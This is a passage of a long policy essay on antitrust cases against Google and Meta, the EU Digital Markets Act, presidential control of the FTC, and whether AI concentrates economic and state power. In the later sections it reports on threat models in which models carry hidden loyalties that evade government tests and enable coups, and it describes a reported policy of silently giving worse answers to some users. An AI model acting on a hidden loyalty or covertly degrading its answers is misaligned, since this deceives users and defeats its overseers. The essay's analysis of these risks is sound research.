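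Google must instead let websites use either product without the other and give rival ad servers AdX's bids on equal terms. AdX keeps 20 percent of each sale. The government's own expert estimated that ending just one of Google's pricing rules would cut that to about 16.6 percent, so a website selling $100 of ad space would keep about $83.40 instead of $80. A monitor will check compliance for six years, although the government had asked for 15, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* describes an October dispute over choosing the monitor, in which each side wanted to write the list of candidates and let the other pick from it. The government's list would better protect the monitor from capture by Google.

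The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome substantial relief. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Although the order is long, its effect on who controls the market will probably be less substantial, but nobody can be sure until the remedies start.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department, did worse against Meta. It sued in December 2020 to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. In opposing the FTC's appeal, Meta argues that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The same appeals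 court will hear the Meta case and the Google search case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up technology companies. The government did not concentrate power in itself, since no official acquired a search engine or a seat on Google's board, but it didn't disperse much power either. The search case against Google is in its seventh year with the first appeal still pending, whereas the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil less than five years after the government sued. Delay can help if new competitors arrive in the meantime, as Boasberg thought they had in Meta's case. In search, it may instead have given Google time to build a lead in AI.

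### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union tried to avoid such long cases by setting companies' duties in advance. Its Digital Markets Act covers companies it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has EU sales of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of at least €75 billion. The company must also run a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company is a monopolist or has harmed anyone.

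Since March 2024, gatekeepers have had to allow other app stores and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. They may not rank their own products above rivals' or combine a person's data from different services without consent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeat offences. For systematic violations, the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business. Like Harrington's cap on estates, the act has a published threshold, but it mostly limits what large owners can do and leaves their holdings intact.

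The Commission imposed the first fines under the act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell their customers, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and giving up their data. Each fine was about 0.15 percent of the company's worldwide sales in 2024. At the end of 2025 these were the only fines under the act, and both companies had challenged them in court.

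European judges sometimes overrule the Commission. In 2019 the Commission used older competition law to fine Google €1.49 billion over contracts for search advertising, and a court annulled the fine in 2024. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended setting aside that judgment and sending the case back, so it was still undecided seven years after the fine whether Google would have to pay.

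American officials complain that the act discriminates against American companies, which were five of the first six gatekeepers. The sixth was Chinese, and the Commission later added Booking, based in Amsterdam. The thresholds are the same for everyone, although the people who wrote them knew roughly which companies they would cover. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology, again under competition law, Trump threatened trade retaliation the same day. An enforcer independent of local companies may still give way to a foreign government that defends its own companies.

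### Who should control the enforcer

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it tried to prevent any one person from controlling the agency. The FTC has five commissioners, at most three from the same party, who serve seven-year terms. A president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld her removal 6–3 and struck down the limits on dismissal.

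Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law and collects penalties worth billions of dollars. If no elected official can dismiss its members, he reasoned, the public has little control over how they use these powers. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," he wrote, quoting an earlier decision. Roberts also doubted that protected agencies are independent, because insulating them from the president tends to make them more obedient to Congress.

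This argument counts against the view that dispersing authority is always safer, and it would also have applied to Eucken's independent monopoly office. But an election every four years is a crude way to supervise an agency, because a voter who dislikes how the president handled one merger must weigh that against taxes, wars and everything else.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argues that Congress wanted to stop presidents from using such agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. If a president can dismiss all the commissioners from the other party, requiring seats for both parties achieves little. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left, neither a Democrat. Sotomayor points out that presidents already chose the chair and influenced the budget, so the agency's priorities did change after elections. Both sides can draw on James Madison, who in 1789 defended the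 president's power to remove officials but thought there might be good reasons to protect an officer whose duties were partly judicial.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned in his concurrence that the president now controls the legislative and judicial powers that Congress gave to these agencies. Congress granted those powers by simple majorities but would need two-thirds of both houses to take them back over a president's veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to return them to Congress and to judges, which would leave the president with a weaker enforcer. Sotomayor would keep the enforcer strong and make it harder for one person to direct. Either approach might work, but the ruling alone doesn't put either into effect.

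FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Slaughter's complaint that presidents can now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she contests her removal. In the ABA Journal, law professor Gillian Metzger calls the language of the FTC ruling exceptionally broad and notes that it makes no exception for ordinary civil servants' protections.

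### Claims of influence over mergers

Several people say that political connections have already affected merger decisions. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, a rival maker of network equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial, on terms that let the deal go ahead. In July the department dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, then said publicly that lobbyists with friends among the department's leaders had obtained the settlement over the objections of the antitrust staff.

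The department denied this and said it had settled on the merits. Alford had inside knowledge of the case, but he had just lost his job, which makes his account important evidence but not proof. Gail Slater, the head of the antitrust division, left in February 2026 after reports of conflict with her superiors. In September, NDTV Profit's *Google Avoids Breakup As Judge Orders Ad Tech Unit Changes* described Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, as overseeing antitrust enforcement.

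Other agencies have faced similar suspicions. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved the $8 billion merger of Paramount and Skydance. About three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over an interview on its television network, CBS. The commission's chairman denied that the settlement and the approval were connected. Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at CBS. In December Trump said he would be involved in deciding whether Netflix could buy Warner Bros.

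In June 2025, the FTC approved a settlement allowing two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on the condition that the merged company not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and faced a separate FTC investigation, challenged the agency in court. Appeals judges questioned its lawyer in October 2026 about how the investigation and the settlement had harmed it (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The FTC can defend the condition as a ban on advertising boycotts, but the condition also gives an agency under presidential control some say over which news outlets receive advertising.

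Companies can probably influence merger reviews more easily than monopoly cases. A company that wants to merge needs an official's permission quickly and can negotiate for it in private, whereas the government has to prove a monopoly case in open court. Meta paid $25 million in January 2025 to settle a separate lawsuit that Trump had brought, but the FTC still took its monopoly case against the company to trial that April and appealed when it lost. This is evidence that companies can't simply pay to end such cases. The problem of companies influencing merger cases predates Trump. The Nixon administration settled a merger case against the conglomerate ITT in 1971, around the time an ITT subsidiary pledged money for the Republican convention. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring a judge to decide whether such settlements are in the public interest.

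The Justice Department's antitrust officials never had the protection that the FTC's commissioners lost, so the Slaughter ruling can't have caused the Juniper case. The case may show what to expect from the FTC now, but the Justice Department also pursued Google for six years under two presidents.

### How far the cases can be compared

Of the four governments, only the United States and the European Union had independent courts. They also had competitive elections and a free press, and we can't separate the effects of these with only four cases. All four governments could cite a law worded in general terms, so the wording can't explain why the outcomes differed. The type of asset may explain why Russia took all of Yukos while China settled for a 1 percent stake and a board seat. An oil field can't be moved and produces oil for any owner, but a technology company depends on engineers who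 can leave.

Comparing companies under the same government avoids some of these problems. Sibneft and Yukos used similar tax schemes and faced the same courts, so their owners' different fates are fairly good evidence of selective enforcement. The American comparison is weaker because Paramount needed approval for a merger, while Meta was defending itself in court.

The FTC's monopoly case against Amazon, which has not yet gone to trial, may be a better American test. If Trump told the commissioners to settle it, they would have to obey or risk losing their jobs. But a settlement wouldn't prove that he had intervened, because the FTC could also want to avoid another trial after losing to Meta.

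## Whether AI concentrates power, and who could disperse it

Google and Meta, which American judges have declined to break up, are among the largest investors in AI. Several writers expect AI to give a few companies or governments much more power than a search engine or a social network could. Others think competition is already spreading the technology widely. Even if AI concentrates power, a government may not be the right body to disperse it.

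### The advantages of scale

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and a large run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months. So far, developers have made models more capable fairly predictably by using more chips, data and electricity. In the 1970s, computers were becoming small and cheap enough for hobbyists to own. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post whose author works on AI safety, contrasts this with AI systems, which are getting bigger. The author worries that the few who can afford them may capture all the value they produce.

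A model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more question. This makes AI look like a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second line between the same two towns duplicates most of the cost of the first.

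Scale could matter even more once AI systems do most AI research. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company with a big enough head start could stay ahead even if competitors started the same loop a few months later. Hadshar accepts that the loop may fizzle out. Nobody knows whether it will, because that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

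Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks two things have kept economies of scale from giving everything to one company. In his essay *Balance of power* (2025), he writes that large organisations are clumsy, and that knowledge leaks from leaders to followers when people change jobs or copy products. He fears that automation makes large organisations less clumsy and that modern products are much harder to copy.

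### Fewer people to persuade

The owners of Hacienda Luisita needed cane cutters, mill hands and armed men, any of whom could in principle refuse. Hadshar gives the larger examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Anyone leading such an undertaking has to convince a lot of people that it is at least acceptable, but a small group with enough AI workers would not have to.

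In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar adds that even a billionaire can't easily turn money into labour today, because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, and organisations become less efficient as they grow. But a company with enough chips could copy an AI worker millions of times. In terms of the workable range, this would reduce the share of their strength that ordinary people can combine, because they couldn't put pressure on a company by striking if it didn't employ them.

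In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) takes this argument furthest, describing a "tail risk" that he considers unlikely but catastrophic. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. They also had an interest in public schools and hospitals because industry needed skilled, healthy workers. If machines did the work, he argues, elites would have neither reason to share their wealth, and a promised basic income might never arrive. Even a feudal lord needed a steward and a blacksmith, but a rich family with enough robots could grow its own food and put up its own buildings, leaving the state no market transactions to tax.

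Carvalho thinks this could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because the people who already had capital and connections would benefit most. Competition among AI companies therefore doesn't resolve this part of his argument.

He may be too quick to assume that people without economic value lose their political power. Pensioners no longer work, but elected governments still treat them generously because they vote. Hadshar compares the danger to the "resource curse" of oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Neither example is fully reassuring, since pensioners have working relatives and most Norwegians still have jobs.

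### Use without control

Someone who bought a loom could take it apart and learn how to build another, but people who use an AI model over the internet can't inspect it, and the company can change or withdraw it overnight. Buterin sees this as a general change in technology, with products now reaching billions of people without giving them any control over those products.

Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives an example from mid-2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less troubled by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

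Dependence makes this kind of control more valuable. Carvalho points out that a business that has dismissed its staff and reorganised itself around AI can't easily go back. Its AI suppliers could then raise their prices and take most of its profits, especially if they acted together. Cosmos Institute describes a more extreme form of dependence, which the priest and social critic Ivan Illich called "radical monopoly". Cars led people to build sprawling cities where walking was no longer practical, and breaking up a car company would not have made those cities walkable again.

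People may also come to depend on AI to understand events. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will need AI systems to filter information, and those systems may favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked what the training rewarded. Such bias could weaken resistance because, as in Weingast's game, groups can act together only if they recognise the same violation. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the dangers.

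Hadshar thinks the greatest risk comes from several of these developments at once. A company might train secret loyalties into models that governments and armies later use, which would make a coup possible with few human accomplices. It might also become so rich that governments depended more on its taxes than on their citizens'. In the interview she describes a country that still holds elections after most people have lost their jobs. Parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates, and the candidates compete by offering better state handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

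Nearly everyone, including most rich and powerful people, would lose if AI concentrated power, so they have good reason to prevent it. But Hadshar says they may notice too late or be distracted by a war or mass unemployment. Owners of capital may also become so much richer that they stop objecting, like the group that takes the ruler's bribe in Weingast's game. She calls the economic routes to concentration quite speculative. If AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

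### What the figures show

Current investment supports the argument from scale. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan $725 billion in capital spending for the year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, but few newcomers could raise even a small part of it.

The number of frontier developers is small but has changed over time. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. They point out that Google was the obvious candidate for a monopoly in 2017, because it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had ample money and computers. Two start-ups still overtook it. Those start-ups then took money from large technology companies, and in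 February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib argue, however, that no large technology company owns or controls either start-up outright.

Open-weight models are the best evidence that AI is not concentrating control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models, and the developers can't take away that access. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the most advanced models.

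How reassuring this is depends on what people use AI for. A firm that wants its invoices processed can wait four months, but four months could be decisive in a cyberattack or if AI research starts to speed itself up. Users of open models also still need chips, which come from a much more concentrated industry.

### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, accept that training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. But they argue that the market is large enough, relative to the cost of training, to support several companies. By their figures, training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI about $1 billion, while the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and may have spent around $5 billion running its models for users.

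Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI companies behind the leader can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better one for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. They suggest that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a second railway could soon have competed with the first on price.

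Diminishing returns also help followers. In the 2020 scaling estimates that the essay cites, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power has a prediction error only about 12 percent higher. But a small difference in error can mean a large difference in which tasks a model can finish, so the 12 percent figure may understate the leader's advantage.

Goldstein and Salib think critics are out of date in fearing that AI companies will gain an advantage from their users' data, much as a social network becomes more useful when more people join. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Well-designed problems matter more for this than a large collection of users' chats. Goldstein and Salib concede that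 data from people at work could become important if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's.

The falling cost of catching up is less helpful to followers than it first appears. The essay also cites a 2024 estimate that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. A model that was at the frontier L months ago therefore cost 2^(−L/8) as much as today's leading model, and the cost of matching it has since fallen by the same factor again. Staying L months behind should cost this fraction of what the leader pays:

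2^(−L/8) × 2^(−L/8) = 2^(−L/4)

| Months behind the frontier | Share of the leader's cost | Cost if the leader pays $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | $500 million |
| 8 | 1/4 | $250 million |
| 16 | 1/16 | about $63 million |
| 24 | 1/64 | about $16 million |

Matching a two-year-old model is cheap, but staying four months behind the leader costs half as much as leading, and both costs double every eight months. These figures are rough, and followers can save money by training on a leader's outputs. Even so, if costs keep rising at this pace, the number of close followers will depend on how long investors will pay.

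Several developments would refute Goldstein and Salib. Open models could come to lag by years instead of months, or their developers could stop publishing them. Training could become so expensive compared with revenue that only one or two companies could afford it. Rising prices without better quality would be direct evidence of market power, but so far prices have fallen. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its o3 model, and later that year $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

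Their argument covers only the market for models, not chips and cloud computing, which they agree look considerably more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers the whole supply chain and finds parts of it monopolistic or oligopolistic.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which they are right about competition, yet a few companies still have enormous power. In 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of a world economy worth $672 trillion. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1 percent, or $100 billion, as profit. Economists would say these companies lack market power because they can't raise their prices. But whether they could make people obey them depends on how easily a customer refused by one company could switch to another.

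### A stronger competition authority

Carvalho wants competition policy to return to the aim of Senator John Sherman, who warned in 1890 against submitting to an "autocrat of trade". Regulators would then have to measure who controls the economy as well as each company's share of a market. Suppose an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but effectively owns only about $90 billion of them:

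(0.51 × 100) + (0.51² × 100) + (0.51³ × 100) ≈ 90

An authority that looked only at market shares might miss this. The same problem could arise in AI if companies that seem to compete have the same investors.

Others propose stronger measures. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider regulating AI companies somewhat like public utilities, or creating a public competitor. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes neutrality rules for suppliers of computing power and, as a last resort, nationalising the supply. Goldstein and Salib object that utility regulation lets one firm dominate and makes officials decide what counts as a good product. Leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will work, so officials would probably choose badly.

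Hadshar puts more weight on transparency and audits. Auditors would test models for hidden loyalties, and legislators would have access to systems as good as the executive's. An auditor doesn't need to own or run a company, so audits add less to the state's power than nationalisation does. But Hadshar warns that government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power, even as it makes it harder for a company to do so.

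The bigger problem is that the government may want a concentrated industry. Carvalho predicts that fear of China and the need for economic growth will lead the US government to exempt leading developers from ordinary rules, protect them from spies and limit their competition. With this help they could buy up energy suppliers and chip makers until much of the economy belonged to what he calls the "AI complex". He cites Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure project that its backers announced at the White House in January 2025. A government that relied on these companies for its security would have little interest in breaking them up.

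Carvalho expects lobbying to be the main obstacle to his proposals. To make lobbying less effective, he would choose some legislators by lot, which resembles Bagg's proposal for citizen juries. He also wants other democracies to develop their own AI systems so that they don't depend on the United States. This would disperse power among countries, though not necessarily within them.

A competition case over AI could also take as long as the one over Google's search engine, and the market in dispute may no longer exist by the time a judge orders a remedy.

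### A government that is a game

Buterin distrusts large governments as much as large companies. He wants government to be "a game, not a player", setting rules under which people pursue their own aims but having no aims of its own. Eucken similarly thought the state could plan the forms of the economy but not its process.

These rules would force technology to spread. Buterin's examples include the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging socket, bans on non-compete agreements, and China's demands that foreign companies share their technology. He also suggests higher taxes on companies whose products are more proprietary. He defends people who build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission.

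Some of these measures need very little enforcement. A non-compete agreement stops employees from joining a rival only if a court will enforce it. California's courts have refused to enforce most such agreements since the nineteenth century, and Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and start a competitor. The German court that upheld cartel contracts in 1897 could have weakened the cartels by refusing to enforce those contracts. A rule requiring a standard phone socket is also easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether a phone has one.

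A requirement to share advanced AI models would be much harder to enforce. Officials would have to decide which models it covered and how soon companies had to release them, then check that companies had not released weaker versions instead. A tax on proprietary technology would require them to measure how proprietary each product was. Such decisions could be worth billions of dollars to a company, so Stigler would have expected the industry to try to take over the agency making them.

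China's technology transfer rules are an odd model for Buterin's scheme, in which the government is not supposed to compete for power itself, because China designed them to strengthen its own industry. A state that can force companies to hand over technology can do so for its own benefit. Buterin's scheme needs the courts and divided powers that earlier writers wanted, but the mandates he proposes don't create them.

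Spreading powerful technology also spreads the means of doing harm. Buterin proposes developing defensive technology faster, such as more secure software and better protection against disease. This may work against some threats, but a mandate could take effect before the defences were ready.

### Professions, insurers and universities

Cosmos Institute would have existing institutions do much of the work of governing AI. It wants them to serve as Tocqueville's overlapping associations, and relies on the political economist Elinor Ostrom to explain how such bodies can last.

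Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities managed without state regulation or private ownership. Many of these arrangements failed, but some had lasted for centuries. In the successful ones, the people who used the resource governed it and suffered the consequences of bad rules. They noticed cheating during their ordinary work and had other ways to enforce the rules if one failed. Larger bodies often settled disputes that local ones couldn't. In eastern Spain, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, while a tribunal in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities.

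The essay applies this to medicine. Cancer doctors learn how well an AI system works by using it with patients, so a central regulator can't have their knowledge in advance. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on an unsafe tool, a purchasing officer could refuse to buy it, and an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignored professional standards. An AI company would then have to satisfy many independent bodies, which is harder than capturing one regulator. The state would still handle a few larger problems, such as protecting model weights from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

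The essay concedes that no number of such institutions can end the concentration of frontier AI production. Doctors can reject a diagnostic tool, but if every alternative runs on one of three companies' models, their choice does little to disperse power. The plan might still restrain how those companies use their power, provided the professions make up enough of their market.

Ostrom's farmers are also an imperfect model for professional bodies. The farmers set the rules for water and depended on the harvest, whereas many of the consequences of a medical board's decisions fall on patients. One reader of the essay commented that taxi drivers could declare self-driving cars unsafe when their real concern was their jobs. The essay criticises community forums because organised minorities tend to take them over, but professional associations are also organised minorities.

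These institutions are less independent of the state than they appear. A medical licence matters mainly because the law forbids people to practise without one. The institutions also need human professionals. If hospitals replaced most of their cancer doctors with AI, the remaining doctors would know less about how the AI performed in practice and would have less power to refuse it. Hadshar expects AI to automate the work of judges, journalists and civil servants, who also help prevent power from becoming concentrated.

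### Competition and open models

Goldstein and Salib think governments should do "nothing, at least for now". They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that innovation is fastest when companies face serious competition but can still profit from their inventions. A developer that leads for a few months earns enough to justify its investment, and then its competitors take the profits away. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* likewise argues that lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition are still hard to find several years into the AI boom.

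Howard (2026), in *Power diffusion through pluralism*, makes a case that depends less on prices. If a few companies control similar AI systems that advise everyone, they have power that nobody should have. If many companies, governments and communities offer systems with different values, each developer has only limited influence, which the genuine consent of its users can make legitimate. But their consent doesn't cover people who never chose the system, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI.

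This approach depends on a few companies' willingness to give away expensive models. Goldstein and Salib name Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and any of these developers could stop doing so. The two Chinese developers are subject to a government that no court can restrain. Carvalho thinks a race between countries could lead companies to abandon open models.

Konwinski proposes an open research commons in which universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power. It would need public investment as well as donations, and he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards better methods. That is possible, but public funding would also leave the commons dependent on the government.

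Windows on Theory warns against trying to reach a decentralised future by centralised means. It accepts that the risks of AI are real but points out that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to take away freedom. But publishing a model's weights can't be undone. If some models could help people make biological weapons, somebody has to decide which ones are safe to publish, and whoever decides will have power over every developer.

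## What AI adds to the power of the enforcing state

A government that decides which AI models companies may publish will probably use AI itself. Until now, every ruler has needed many people to carry out his decisions, and those people could refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains. Kapp gave up after four days, although he had soldiers in the capital. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow held the main ministries, but commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

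Taxpayers restrain rulers more slowly. English kings who couldn't pay for a war from their own funds had to bargain with Parliament, and factory work later gave ordinary people more bargaining power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) quotes Van Noort's argument that when a large share of jobs are in manufacturing, mass protest is more likely and harder to suppress, which favours democracy.

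Soldiers' ability to refuse orders often failed to restrain the state. In 1989 one Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but others obeyed. Disobedience could also protect the wrong people, as when Philippine field commanders helped defeat President Aquino's 1988 order to disband vigilante groups. An army that carried out every command would have helped Aquino enforce her orders, but it would also have made her predecessor, Marcos, much harder to remove.

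### Governing without people who can refuse

AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on all of these people. Armed drones that choose their own targets could replace some soldiers, and software that reads files and decides cases could replace clerks. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would also need its other taxpayers much less, a situation Hadshar compares to that of oil states.

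*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could take advantage of this. A head of government could have the army's AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone who helps develop the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that the government's tests miss. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan far better than anyone who might stop them. A traditional coup fails if enough officials stay at home, as they did in Berlin. If AI systems did those officials' jobs, the plotters would need very few accomplices.

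This forecast concerns something nobody has tried. It depends largely on whether governments will give AI systems real power to use force before they can tell whom those systems obey. Armies are often slow to trust new equipment, but a government that expects its enemy to automate first has a reason to hurry.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. States and economies, it argues, have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI saves money, and a country that refuses to do so may fall behind its rivals. Each step is sensible by itself, but it makes the public's cooperation less necessary and gives officials less reason to keep the public content. The paper also warns that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible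 to humans" (quoted in Kolt, *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026).

Gradual change leaves more time to respond than a coup does, since voters can dismiss a government long before it has replaced all its clerks with AI. But voters may not want to, because each replacement may also improve public services. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence to reinforce one another, because people who matter less to the economy will also have less say over the laws that might protect them.

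### Too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues use Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to describe two opposite dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A state that used AGI could come to dominate society. But if private groups adopted it much faster than the state did, the state might become too weak to govern.

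Both dangers depend partly on how much a government can see. A government could use AI to monitor every street camera continuously, whereas today officers usually check footage only after someone reports a crime. But private groups could use AI to create complicated financial structures and false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any regulator could follow. Bullock and colleagues compare these opposing effects to those of digital payments, which helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, and Bitcoin, which made some kinds of money laundering easier.

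Automating officials' decisions could make the state more impartial. The US tax agency uses fairly crude software to open audits of people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think a more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and analyze the complicated returns of the rich. Mann thought democratic states were weak against dominant groups. Part of the reason may be that rich people's affairs cost so much to examine. If so, AI auditors would make it easier to enforce a wealth tax or a cap on estates.

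Bullock and colleagues also say it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably reproduce the loyalties that human officials bring to their work. An official who fears prison has a reason to refuse an illegal order, but nobody can punish an AI system in the same sense. If many agencies use the same model, one mistake or one corrupt instruction can affect all of them.

AI could also change the structure of the agencies. In a traditional welfare office, an official meets the claimant and uses some judgement. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, software makes routine decisions and few officials deal with the public. AGI could extend this to work that now requires judgement, perhaps through one vast system that runs copies of itself wherever the government needs them. Bullock and colleagues suggest centralised control may be the most important danger. They expect very few people to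 make the decisions unless designers deliberately provide for decentralised control, and they consider such concentration incompatible with a free society.

They also describe a more traditional arrangement, in which AI agents fill the separate offices that people hold now. This might preserve less independence than it appears to. Kolt points out that an agent that drafts laws and an agent that judges cases could both run on one company's model and share its values. Montesquieu made a similar objection to Venice, where the separate councils were all made up of nobles.

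AI could also change democratic processes. Some researchers have proposed "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could comment on policy or vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues think it would be reasonable to use a twin that represented a person's interests accurately in 99 percent of cases, and that elected representatives might then mainly oversee the system. But a 1 percent error rate could decide a close election. If 100 million twins voted, about a million would vote wrongly. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if all the errors favoured the same side, they would change the margin by two million votes.

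Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who delegate their political choices to a machine give up a meaningful role in democracy. Tocqueville had a similar worry about a mild, all-providing state.

Better information doesn't always make a state stronger. In a field evaluation that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in responding because it had no clear procedure for acting on the findings. AI agents might eventually handle that work too, but somebody would have to give them the authority.

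### The case that AI weakens governments

Bullock and colleagues don't say which of their two dangers is more likely. Samuel Hammond, the second author, was more definite in an earlier essay, *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expected AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society.

Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring easier still, but Hammond argues that liberal constitutions restrict what governments can do with it and leave private organisations much freer. He imagines an AI lie detector that is almost never wrong. The Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, would limit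 the government's use of it. But an employer could secretly record a worker's face and analyse the recording, and the law against compulsory lie detector tests would be almost impossible to enforce.

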